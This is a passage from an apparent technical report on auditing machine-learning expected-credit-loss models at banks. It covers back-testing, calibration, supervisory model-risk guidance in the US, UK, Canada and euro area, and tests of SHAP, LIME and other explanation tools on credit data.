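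The rule for measuring a misstatement further weakens the test. Under PCAOB standards, if the recorded figure falls outside a well-supported range, the misstatement is the difference between that figure and the closest reasonable estimate. If the bank had recorded £85m, the misstatement would be £13m, because the range starts at £98m, even though the challenger's figure is £34m above the recorded one. On this evidence alone, the auditor could report a material error only if the bank had recorded less than £78m or more than £146m, which correspond to average PDs of about 2.2% and 4.2%.

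AS 2501 sets no maximum width for the range, but every outcome in it must be reasonable and supported by enough evidence. An auditor cannot widen the range just to include the bank's figure, and should look for grounds to narrow it. For example, the 2.8% version may have used records that ended before a sharp rise in household bills. If the auditor rejects every version below 3.2% for reasons like this, the range becomes £112m to £126m, and the bank's £105m is misstated by £7m. That is below materiality, but the auditor has to add it to any other errors.

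The position within the range also matters. The bank's £105m figure is a quarter of the way up from the bottom. That means little for one component, but if its LGD, EAD and economic forecasts are all near the favourable end too, the pattern suggests bias. The Basel Committee tells audit committees to ask about this.

Since nobody knows the true PD, a disagreement between the two models does not show which is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any fault in the bank's records will also affect a challenger trained on them. For example, if the sold accounts are missing from those records, both models will underestimate PD.

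De Palma and colleagues use challengers for a different purpose. They train a simple model, such as a logistic regression or a single decision tree, to test whether the complex model predicts well enough by comparison to justify its complexity. An external auditor cannot insist on a simpler model, and the accounting rules do not require one. But if the simple model performs about as well, the auditor can read it and compare the complex model with it. The customers on whom the two models disagree most are then a good place to look for errors.

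Comparing the allowance with those of other banks takes less work but provides weaker evidence. An allowance of £105m on £5bn of lending is 2.1%, which the auditor can compare with the ratio at other card lenders. The Basel Committee says such comparisons do not usually produce persuasive evidence but help identify areas to investigate.

### Sensitivity tests

In a sensitivity test, the auditor changes an input or assumption and records how much the allowance changes. Raising LGD from 70% to 75% adds £7.5m in this portfolio, while raising the average PD from 3.0% to 3.4% adds £14m. These results help the auditor decide where to spend time. The Global Public Policy Committee recommends testing the movement of loans between stages as well as the loss estimate within each stage, because for unsecured consumer loans the stage threshold may have the largest effect on the total.

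A boosted tree model splits customers at particular input values, so its output stays flat between those values and jumps when an input crosses one. Moving a customer's card use from 70% to 78% of the limit might change nothing, and moving it to 81% might double the PD. The auditor therefore has to test many values, whereas two or three describe a regression well because its output changes smoothly. The auditor also has to change several inputs together, since the effect of one may depend on another.

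Auditors are particularly concerned with how the model responds to a severe recession. A tree has no splits beyond the highest value in its training data, so its output stops changing there. If unemployment never exceeded 6% in the bank's records and a boosted tree model uses unemployment directly, it will give the same PD at 6% and at 10%. An auditor can find this within minutes by running the model on both values. The bank may already deal with this by applying its economic forecasts in a separate model or an overlay, in which case the auditor would test that instead.

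A sensitivity test cannot establish the correct response. More unemployment should normally mean more defaults, and a model that shows the opposite for most customers needs an explanation. But common sense gives only the direction of the effect, and even that can be wrong. The IAASB points out that customers may use more of their credit limits in a mild recession and less in a severe one. To check the size of the effect, the IAASB's example compares the losses projected under each scenario with those in past recessions. Explanation software such as SHAP can help identify which inputs to vary, though its reliability is a separate question.

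### Back-testing against actual defaults

Back-testing comes closest to direct evidence, and it needs no access to the model's workings. The auditor compares last year's probabilities of default (PDs) with the defaults that followed. For example, the model might have predicted 3,000 defaults in a random sample of 100,000 accounts, of which 3,400 defaulted.

If customers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

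**√(100,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 54**

The gap of 400 is about 7.4 standard deviations. Chance would almost never produce that, and the auditor would reject the model.

But defaults are not independent, and a common way to represent this is the one-factor model. It treats each customer's finances as a mixture of the economy, which everyone shares, and personal circumstances. The "asset correlation" sets the weight of the shared part, and here it is 4%. In a year when the economy is *z* standard deviations above or below its average, the default rate is

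**Φ((Φ⁻¹(0.03) − √0.04 × z) / √0.96)**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average year (*z* = 0) gives a default rate of 2.7%, a moderately bad one (*z* = −1) gives 4.3% and a moderately good one (*z* = 1) gives 1.7%. Over many years, the rate averages 3.0% with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, or 1,400 defaults in this sample. The gap of 400 is now only about 0.3 standard deviations, and roughly one year in three would be at least as bad.

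The same result therefore looks like either overwhelming evidence against the model or almost none, depending on what the auditor assumes about correlation. More years of data would slowly help settle the question, but more accounts would not, since they all went through the same year. If the true average were 3.4%, it would take about 50 years of independent results for the gap to reach two standard deviations. Banks do not have 50 years of comparable card data, and a newly built boosted model may have only one year of live results.

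A better test is to rerun last year's model with the unemployment and interest rates that actually occurred, which removes errors in the economic forecast from the comparison. If the model now predicts 3,350 defaults, most of the gap came from the forecast, and the auditor can ask whether that forecast was reasonable when the bank made it. If it predicts only 3,050, the forecast explains little of the gap, and the 350 defaults still missed are strong evidence against the PD model. This test works only if the model responds properly to economic conditions, which the auditor checks with the sensitivity tests.

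The Basel Committee likewise regards actual outcomes as more persuasive evidence but warns that nobody can verify an ECL estimate in retrospect, because it is an average over several scenarios and only one of them happens. A difference between the estimate and the outcome does not make last year's accounts wrong if it was caused by information that was unavailable when they were prepared.

### Ranking borrowers and getting the level right

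Many tests of credit models instead measure how well the model ranks customers by risk. The usual statistic is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen customer who defaulted had a higher PD than a randomly chosen customer who did not. Random ranking scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

Ranking is vital for deciding who gets a loan, but an allowance also depends on whether the PDs are at the right level, which statisticians call calibration. Suppose an error raises every PD in the card portfolio by a fifth, so that customers at 1%, 3% and 5% move to 1.2%, 3.6% and 6%. Their order doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either. But the average PD rises from 3.0% to 3.6% and the allowance from £105m to £126m, an increase of £21m, which is larger than materiality.

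Auditors should keep this in mind when they borrow from the UniCredit programme, because its main performance tests use AUC. De Palma and colleagues demonstrate the tests on a boosted model trained on public data about 1,000 German borrowers. The AUC was 72.0% on the training data and 69.3% on 200 borrowers held back for testing. The relative fall of 3.7% is within the 5% to 10% limit they describe as usual, so they see no serious overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn accidents of its training data. They then drew 100 random subsamples of 100 borrowers from the 200. The middle 90% of the AUCs ran from 63.5% to 75.3%, and 36 of the 100 were more than 5% below the training figure. Their conclusion that there is no strong evidence of overfitting is fair, but the spread is so wide that a test on 200 borrowers could hardly have detected a moderate problem.

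De Palma and colleagues use another table in the same paper to test for discrimination between men and women, but its figures also allow a rough calibration check. Across all 1,000 borrowers, the average PD of 30.4% was very close to the default rate of 30.0%, but the match was poor within each of the two risk classes. The PDs implied about 78 defaults among the 592 safer borrowers, where 42 occurred, and about 226 among the 408 riskier borrowers, where 258 occurred. These errors nearly cancel only because of the proportions of safer and riskier borrowers in the sample. With 800 safer borrowers and 200 riskier ones, and the same average PD and default rate in each class, the model would predict about 216 defaults and about 183 would occur, an overestimate of 18%.

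A back-test should compare predicted and actual defaults within bands of predicted default probability as well as in total. It should also weight the results by balance, because an allowance is a sum of money and customers with large debts may behave differently. If a bank uses boosted trees only to sort customers into grades, this back-test covers most of what matters for the total allowance.

### Testing the move to stage 2

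The SICR threshold needs its own tests because nobody can observe a "significant" increase in risk. The Basel Committee suggests varying the threshold to see how the timing of transfers changes, reading individual loan files, and investigating cases in which managers overrode the bank's own rule. An auditor can also check how long customers who defaulted had spent in stage 2 before defaulting. If most went from stage 1 to default within a month or two, the bank was recognising lifetime losses too late.

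De Palma and colleagues propose a similar measure for comparing models, called "time-to-default". For each customer who defaulted, they find the month with the largest percentage rise in PD and count the months from there to the default. In their illustration, a boosted model gave earlier warning than a traditional logistic one at every level of risk, though they caution against generalising from it. The test includes only customers who defaulted, so a model that flagged every customer could score well. An auditor should also count false alarms, which would cost money under IFRS 9 because each could move a healthy loan to a lifetime estimate.

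After testing the parts, the auditor considers the total. In the IAASB's card example, the auditor compares the allowance with the previous year's and with those of similar banks, checks that pessimistic scenarios produce larger losses than the central one, and looks for evidence that contradicts management's figure. If arrears rose by a fifth during the year but the allowance stayed at £105m, the auditor would want to know why, even if the individual tests had gone well.

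### Model risk that comes from the accounting rules

Some of the difficulty would remain even if the bank gave up machine learning. In *Unavoidable Model Risk in Expected Credit Loss models under IFRS9 and CECL* (2024), Forrest, an associate of the University of Edinburgh's Credit Research Centre, argues that the accounting framework itself creates or increases model risk, the risk of harm from models that are wrong or misused. Forrest's definition of the framework includes the supervisory guidance and industry practice around the two standards.

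Part of the argument is about the requirement to report a single unbiased number. A statistical model produces a distribution of possible outcomes, and its width shows how uncertain the estimate is. When a bank calculates its capital, it must add a margin for weaknesses in its models, so fixing a weakness lowers the capital it needs. Expected-loss accounting allows no such margin, and adjustments can go up or down, so a bank may gain nothing by improving a model whose average is right but whose uncertainty is large. However, the ban on deliberate caution protects investors, and a bank can still calculate the whole distribution, which an auditor can ask to see.

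Forrest also objects to banks' common practice of comparing predictions with outcomes and adjusting their models at least quarterly. He compares this with rolling a die, where the best prediction is always 3.5. Lowering the prediction after a 2 or raising it after a 5 is a response to noise and makes later predictions worse. In the card portfolio, a bank that raised its average PD to 3.4% after the back-test would add £14m to the allowance because of a result that may be only 0.3 standard deviations from the prediction. An auditor who demanded a correction after every gap between prediction and outcome would worsen this problem.

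The last part of the test covers how the models connect. An IFRS 9 calculation may link dozens or even hundreds of data sources and models, and an error can grow as it passes through them. The rules leave the threshold for stage 2 especially loose. Forrest cites Deloitte figures on the largest UK banks and estimates that the rules define the rate of movement into stage 2 only to within a factor of about two. The estimate is rough because the banks' customers also differ, though he notes that their default rates varied much less.

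Moving customers between stages can also distort a back-test. Suppose a bank has 8,000 customers with a 1% default rate, 1,000 at 4% and 1,000 at 10%, and only the last group is in stage 2. The default rate is 1.33% in stage 1 and 10% in stage 2. The bank then tightens its threshold and moves the 4% group to stage 2, so the rates become 1% and 7%. Both have fallen, yet no customer has become safer and the overall rate is still 2.2%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disagrees with the trend in the whole. A back-test by stage that used the old rates as PDs would find them too high in both stages, while a test of the whole portfolio would find nothing wrong. Forrest advises fixing the level of detail and keeping to it even when another level gives a conflicting picture. An auditor following this advice would choose the level before seeing the results and ask whether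 the bank did the same.

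## What supervisors ask of a bank's model validation

The bank's validators should have tested an opaque model before an external auditor sees it, and their file is often the main record of that work. The file normally describes the training data, the alternatives the developers rejected, the model's results on loans not used in training, and its remaining weaknesses. Validators may spend months on a model that an audit team has a few weeks to examine.

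Auditors may rely on a bank's model validation as one of its controls after testing it, and they use the validators' findings to help decide which parts of the calculation to test themselves. Supervisors do not set auditing standards, but their guidance influences what banks put in the validation file. If a bank validates less because supervisors ask for less, the auditor still needs the same amount of evidence and has to collect more of it directly.

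A model can pass a thorough validation even when the allowance is materially misstated. In the invented card portfolio, the average PD was 3.0%, the allowance was £105m and materiality was £20m. Suppose the bank passes a PD model if the default rate is within 25% of the prediction. A true rate of 3.75% would pass, but it would raise the allowance by about £26m. The auditor therefore has to convert the bank's thresholds into money before treating a pass as evidence about the accounts.

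### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped model validation at American banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies list errors in financial statements among the harms that models can cause, so it is relevant to loss allowances as well as to capital and lending.

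Validation under the guidance begins with conceptual soundness. Validators assess the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and how the developers built and tested it. They can check the weights in a regression against economic theory, but a model made of 500 decision trees has no such weights. The agencies accept that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory.

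This concession is sensible because the alternative is to ask validators for a theory that does not exist, but it changes the evidence in the file. Unlike a theory, a benchmark gives no reason to expect the model to work in new conditions, and interpretability measures give one only if the software describes the model correctly.

The agencies do not say which measures are good enough. An earlier OCC handbook was a little more specific. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook called for a decision on whether the model's explainability was appropriate to its use, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors worldwide. The OCC withdrew that handbook in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance.

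Outcomes analysis usually means back-testing. If the gap between predictions and outcomes repeatedly exceeds the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The agencies also recommend this analysis when a model depends heavily on expert judgement, because the results help show how good the judgement was.

The bank continues to monitor the model after putting it into use, since the bank's customers, products or data may change. The agencies mention overlays as one response to a model that no longer performs as expected. A new overlay in the allowance may therefore mean the bank has found a fault in the model, and the auditor can look for the monitoring report that prompted it.

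Validators normally finish validating a model before the bank first uses it, but the guidance allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limits and consider restricting its use. An auditor can easily compare the validation date with the date the model first affected the accounts.

The agencies also advise banks to assess their models together, because several may share data or assumptions. Suppose the PD, LGD and EAD figures in the card portfolio are each 8% too low, an error that might be acceptable in any one model. The allowance is then 22% too low, because 0.92³ is about 0.78. The correct figure would be £135m, and the £30m shortfall is well above materiality.

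### Effective challenge

Supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis of a model by people with enough expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

An auditor can look for evidence of these conditions in the file. Suppose the validators noticed that the card model's training data left out accounts sold to debt collectors, an omission that lowered the allowance by £17.5m. A good record would contain their objection, the developers' reply, an estimate of the effect and the final decision. If the developers refused to change anything and no senior manager heard about the dispute, the validators were competent but had no influence. A file without objections is harder to interpret, because the model may be good or the validators may have asked too few questions.

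Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the 2011 guidance with its replacement, notes that the older text covered validators' pay, separate reporting lines and authority to challenge developers in more detail. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than organisational structure. The agencies also dropped detailed passages on verifying computer code and benchmarking.

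There is a good argument for the change, since separate reporting lines do not guarantee a careful review. At a small bank, the only person who understands gradient boosting may also work closely with the developers. But an outsider can check reporting lines in minutes, while judging the rigour of a review means repeating some of it. The change therefore gives banks more flexibility but creates more work for auditors, who cannot judge rigour from the validation report alone.

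### Who has to follow the guidance

The agencies state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A US bank is therefore not at fault merely for skipping a step in the guidance, but it cannot ignore a model that endangers the bank. Securities law also requires listed banks to maintain controls over their financial reporting, and the banking agencies' guidance does not change that.

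It is unclear how much banks will relax in practice. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, as an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), notes. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they challenge their AI systems. However, the explicit promise of no criticism gives banks a stronger answer than they had before.

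The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30bn in assets, although a smaller bank with many or complex models may also need it. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1bn. The OCC (2025) had already said in a bulletin that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. A lender with $10bn in assets and a purchased machine learning score may therefore have few validation records, but its auditor needs as firm a basis for an opinion as a large bank's auditor does.

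Whatever the bank's size, the guidance does not cover simple spreadsheet arithmetic, because the agencies define a model as a "complex" quantitative method. A bank might use such arithmetic to calculate an overlay of tens of millions, which would affect the accounts as much as a model error of the same size. The auditor should not assume that a validator has seen the overlay.

The agencies also left generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some autonomy, out of the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning, including gradient boosting, remains covered. If a bank uses a language model to read applicants' incomes from documents and feeds them into a boosted PD model, the guidance covers only the PD model. Mistakes in the incomes could still distort every PD, so the auditor would have to test the incomes as data.

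In April the agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence. In it, the OCC confirms that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. Examiners may adapt those principles to generative or agentic systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, so an auditor cannot count on a bank having validated such a system in any particular way.

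### The UK, Canada and the euro area

British guidance deals with the external audit more directly. Supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took effect in May 2024, covers models used for financial reporting. The PRA invited external auditors to comment on the draft, *CP6/22* (2022), because they assess how banks account for expected credit losses.

Under the final text, a bank should report to its audit committee at least once a year on how well it manages the risk of its financial-reporting models. The PRA's *Overview of the principles* adds that the report should be ready in time for the external auditor to use when assessing the risk of material misstatement. The auditor can still change the audit plan in response to a report that arrives in September, but probably not one that arrives in January. Because the report covers the whole system of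 model management, the auditor still needs the validation files for the most important models.

SS1/23, the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, also tells banks to rate their models by importance and complexity and to validate the higher tiers more intensively. Banks may count poor explainability towards the complexity rating. They should record each model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data behind its estimates, and assume that the risk increases outside them. If the card model's training data contain no unemployment rate above 6%, the bank should warn in the file that a scenario with 10% unemployment is outside the model's range.

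Frequent small updates are another risk. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's response to the consultation, warned that a series of minor recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody had tested. Suppose a bank recalibrates the card model monthly and each update lowers the PDs by 1%. The first update reduces the allowance by about £1m, but after a year the allowance has fallen from £105m to £93m. An auditor can detect this by running the January and December versions on the same customers.

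The PRA also expects an independent review of post-model adjustments, including those a bank calculates without a model. The review covers some of the spreadsheet work that falls outside the American definition of a model.

SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. It does not cover a British card lender that uses the standard capital formulas, even if a boosted model produces the lender's whole loss allowance. The PRA says such firms must still manage model risk but has not applied SS1/23's detailed principles to them. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that a bank need not meet SS1/23 to obtain permission to use internal models and has 12 months to comply after receiving it.

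Canada's Guideline E-23 is broader, covering models across the institution, including machine learning, rather than only those used for capital. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the 2023 draft stated explicitly that validators should ensure relevant stakeholders can understand the model, which other guidelines mostly left implicit.

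The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, which gained a section on machine learning in July 2025, covers only capital models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. The guide does not require a euro-area bank to validate a separate ECL model as it would a capital model. But if the bank reuses part of a capital model in its ECL calculation, the auditor may find a detailed file that supervisors have already examined.

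The auditor should check what purpose the validators approved such a model for. The PRA gives accuracy as a typical objective for accounting provisions, while a capital model may include deliberate caution. Suppose validators approve a capital model with an average PD of 3.3%, of which 0.3 percentage points are a safety margin. The approval may be correct for capital purposes, but a bank that used 3.3% in the card allowance would overstate the allowance by £10.5m.

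### When the vendor withholds the code

Supervisors agree that a bank remains responsible for a model it buys, but they differ on what the bank should do if the vendor withholds the code, data or method.

| Guidance | What the bank should do with a vendor's model |
|---|---|
| United States, 2011 | Adjust the validation, perhaps relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking |
| United States, 2026 | Understand the design, development data and performance; keep comparing results with outcomes |
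| United Kingdom | Confirm that validation met the bank's own standards; check that the vendor's data are relevant; test the model on the bank's own outcomes |
| Japan | Validate with the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates | Treat the model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it |

The American agencies acknowledge that vendors may keep parts of a model secret but still tell banks to understand the data behind it, without explaining how. The PRA is clearer about what is realistic. It notes that vendors don't have to disclose proprietary information, and asks for enough documentation for the bank to validate its own use of the model.

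A bank can validate its use of a vendor's model more easily than the model itself, because the bank and the auditor can count the defaults in each score band without the vendor's help. But the count would not reveal that the vendor had trained the model only on good economic years or had replaced its formula. The bank needs the vendor to disclose both, and a contract that requires notice of changes is more useful to the auditor than a general description of the method.

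### How much opacity to accept

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes accept a model that nobody can fully explain. Many existing guidelines require a bank to understand and document its models, and a complex machine learning model may not meet these requirements if supervisors interpret them strictly. The guidelines also require more explanation for riskier models. Because poor explainability itself raises a model's risk rating, banks face stricter explanation requirements for models that are harder to explain.

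If complex models predict better, banning them might leave a bank managing its lending with a model that it understands but that more often mistakes risky borrowers for safe ones. Explainability is also a matter of degree, so supervisors need not choose between full understanding and none. The paper first proposes, following a recommendation from the European Banking Authority, that developers justify a model's complexity by comparing it with simpler challenger models under varied conditions.

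The more controversial proposal would let a supervisor grant a waiver to a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its output and strengthen human oversight. It might also install a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that stops the model in extreme conditions. For regulatory purposes, including provisions, the paper suggests a more limited waiver, perhaps only for certain types of lending.

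Whether complex models are better is disputed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view of the Canadian supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, a research body, that complex models do not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. A bank may be able to show within a year or two that one model ranks borrowers better than another, because both are tested under the same economic conditions. But a waiver granted for better ranking would be weak support for the figure in the accounts, which depends on the level of the default probabilities.

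Some of the safeguards also suit capital better than accounting. The paper suggests using a stricter output floor to limit the benefit of complex capital models, so that an error cannot push the requirement too low. A similar floor under the allowance could bias it upwards. A circuit breaker that stops the model is more useful, but the bank must still report an allowance that day, so it needs a second model ready. An auditor could also use that second model as a benchmark in ordinary years.

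By contrast, the Emirati central bank's 2022 standards require that a bank not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

This rule has advantages. A bank that does not understand a model may not notice when conditions have moved beyond what the model can handle, and good past results will not reveal the change. The rule also strengthens the bank's position in negotiations, because a vendor that refuses to explain its model loses the sale. A vendor can refuse to give its training data to one bank, but it cannot easily refuse every bank in a country. The auditor should also get a fuller file.

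The difficulty is the word "fully". A strict reading could exclude almost any complex model from a vendor, including one that had predicted defaults well for years. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey, in which half of respondents said that, because of third-party models, they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. If the rule is read loosely, banks might sign statements that they understand a model when they do not. The rule could also push a small lender to replace a good purchased score with its own model, trained on a few hundred defaults.

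The two positions address different causes of opacity. If a vendor is withholding information, the bank can solve this by insisting on disclosure, so a strict rule makes sense and a waiver would reward secrecy. If the bank already has all the code and data, further disclosure cannot make 500 trees readable. A waiver with safeguards is more reasonable in that case, provided the auditor can test the level of the PDs against actual defaults and the bank uses the model only in conditions its data cover.

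## Tests of explanation tools on credit models

A bank that has no theory to explain its 500-tree model will often give the auditor a chart of the model's most important inputs. Software for making such charts is now common, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods in the 2024 survey of British financial firms. Researchers have tested several of these methods on credit data, but mostly for lending decisions, so an auditor has to work out what the results mean for a loss allowance.

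### How the tools work

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's output among its inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The calculation starts from a base value and adds the customer's characteristics one at a time. The effect of each characteristic can depend on which were added before it, so the Shapley value averages that effect over every possible order.

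A model with two inputs, card use and arrears, might give a PD of 2% for a customer with low card use and no arrears, 5% for high card use alone, 6% for arrears alone and 15% for both. The calculation for a customer with both is as follows.

| Order | Card use adds | Arrears add |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 5 − 2 = 3 points | 15 − 5 = 10 points |
| Arrears first | 15 − 6 = 9 points | 6 − 2 = 4 points |
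| Average | 6 points | 7 points |

The averages add up to the full rise of 13 points. On their own, the two inputs would add only 3 and 4 points. The other 6 points come from the combination, and the calculation splits them equally between the inputs. An auditor who sees only "card use 6, arrears 7" would not learn that the two inputs add far more together than they would separately.

Ten inputs can be added in about 3.6 million orders, so software needs shortcuts. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) favours comparing the customer with a single reference case, as in the table, because the software then only has to run the model on mixtures of the customer's values and the reference values. Other versions of the method average over a group of customers.

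The choice of reference group can change whether an explanation counts a feature for or against a customer. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives an example in which a credit score equals 5/3 of a customer's wages plus 2/3 of their savings. Defaulters average 40 in wages and 25 in savings, and the customer has 35 and 40. Compared with defaulters, the customer gains 10 points from savings and loses 8.3 from wages. The same savings would lose the customer points against any group whose savings average more than 40, and both explanations would be correct.

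García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025), in *On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector*, applied SHAP to a real credit risk database and described SHAP's dependence on the portfolio as the method's main drawback. If the bank's other customers change between June and December, SHAP can give a different explanation for a customer even though the model and that customer's data have not changed. An auditor comparing two years should keep the reference group fixed.

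LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of one customer's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results. With boosted trees, the explanation can depend on how far the copies differ from the original. Suppose a customer uses 70% of a card limit and the PD doubles only above 80%. Copies between 65% and 75% would show that card use has no effect, while copies between 50% and 90% would show a large one.

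Permutation importance describes the whole model. The software shuffles the values of one input, such as arrears, among the customers and measures how much worse the predictions become. If two inputs carry almost the same information, both may look unimportant, because the model can still rely on one while the software shuffles the other.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. For an ECL model, it might be the fall in card use that would return a loan to stage 1. Counterfactuals can distinguish cases that have the same SHAP weights. In an example from *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), SHAP gives the loan amount and the applicant's income a weight of 0.5 each, and changing either one would have secured the loan. An applicant who had to change both would get the same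 two weights.

### Checking explanations against a known truth

With real loans, nobody knows how much each input matters, so an explanation can't be checked against the right answer. *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions* (Alonso and Carbó, 2022) avoids this problem by using synthetic data. The two Bank of Spain economists generated 250 datasets that resembled consumer lending and set the importance of each input themselves. They controlled how far each input's values for defaulters overlapped with those for other borrowers, then added noise, misplaced values and blanks. Inputs with little overlap and few of these faults were important by design.

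The researchers trained a boosted tree model and a neural network on each dataset, ranked the inputs with SHAP and permutation importance, and compared each ranking with the true one. To score a comparison, they calculated the share of inputs the two lists had in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, then took a weighted average of those shares. In the version below, the top ten inputs carry about three-quarters of the weight. Identical lists score 1, and two random orderings of 76 inputs would score about 0.17.

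| Model and method | Average score (lowest to highest) | Strength of correlation with true importance |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 0.66 (0.34 to 0.87) | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees, permutation | 0.56 (0.30 to 0.78) | 0.62 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.56 (0.32 to 0.73) | 0.58 |
| Neural network, permutation | 0.56 (0.31 to 0.72) | 0.53 |

SHAP scored clearly better for boosted trees, but the difference for neural networks was not statistically significant. An average of 0.66 is well above chance, but the scores vary widely, and an auditor has only one dataset and no true ranking for comparison. In one dataset with 76 inputs, SHAP put the most important input first but ranked the true second and third at 10th and 15th. *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022), a shorter account by the same economists, includes a milder case with 40 inputs, in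 which SHAP ranked the true second and third at 3rd and 8th. The model in that case had an AUC of 95%, so even excellent ranking of borrowers did not ensure that SHAP ranked the inputs correctly.

These scores probably understate how well SHAP describes a model, because they count the model's errors as well as SHAP's. If the model failed to learn from the second most important input, a faithful explanation should rank that input low, which would reduce the score. In support of this reading, Alonso and Carbó trained 100 deliberately weaker boosted models on 20 of the datasets and found that explanations were less accurate where the models predicted less well. The "true" ranking is also partly a matter of judgement, since they added up the overlap, noise, misplaced values and blanks with equal weight.

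In another respect, the test was too easy. The invented inputs were almost uncorrelated (between −10% and 10%), whereas a bank's records of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late overlap heavily. Both methods treat inputs as independent, so real data should be harder for them. García-Céspedes and colleagues found that the two available types of SHAP gave very similar results on their data even with correlated inputs, which is somewhat reassuring, though both types could share the same error.

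### Testing commercial tools on real credit files

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, and Stanford's business school ran the largest test of explanation tools that lenders can buy. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Seven technology companies applied their tools to the same set of models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME to the test.

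In one task, the researchers treated a predicted PD above 10% as a rejection and had each tool name four inputs that drove the rejection of each of 3,000 applicants. The researchers then checked whether the model also rejected other applicants who were similar on those four inputs. They also improved the four inputs to see whether this lowered the predicted PD more than improving randomly chosen or closely correlated inputs did.

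Some tools passed both checks on simple and complex models, but others did no better than a random choice of inputs. The successful tools all used SHAP and picked the inputs that raised the PD most. Tools that used LIME, or ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, did adequately on simple models but poorly on complex ones.

The sign matters because ranking by size alone can present a factor that lowers PD as a reason for rejection. If arrears raise an applicant's PD by 7 points and a long credit history lowers it by 8, the credit history would rank first. Two tools can therefore run the same SHAP calculation but produce explanations of different quality because of one later line of code, so an auditor learns very little about that quality from reading in a validation file that the bank "used SHAP".

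The better tools largely agreed. They disagreed more on complex models, but most of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. An auditor should therefore ask how important arrears are as a whole before asking about any single measure of them.

In another task, which was closer to an audit of an allowance, the companies explained how a model's predictions changed when the researchers ran it on data from a different period. Some tools identified inputs that accounted for a significant part of the change. An auditor could use such a tool to investigate why, for example, a bank's average PD fell from 3.4% to 3.0% during the year.

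Blattner, Stark and colleagues point out that without a known truth, they could only compare tools with each other and with simple benchmarks. Their models had also undergone less testing than a lender's own, and the data provider had masked the names of some inputs, so the companies could not fully use their knowledge of lending.

### Agreement and stability

Researchers have since looked more closely at whether explanations agree with each other and stay the same when the data change slightly. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compares six methods on a public dataset of German borrowers. Three versions of SHAP chose the same ten most important inputs, but LIME's top ten included only six of these. SHAP scored best for consistency and LIME for stability, so the method an auditor trusted would depend on the criterion they chose. The three versions of SHAP share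 the same basic calculation, so their agreement should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) concludes from tests on real and synthetic data that good predictions alone do not make a model reliable. An auditor can run a simple stability test by retraining the model on resampled data and checking whether the most important inputs keep the same ranking. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, which varies the proportion of defaulters in four public datasets and tracks the SHAP and LIME rankings.

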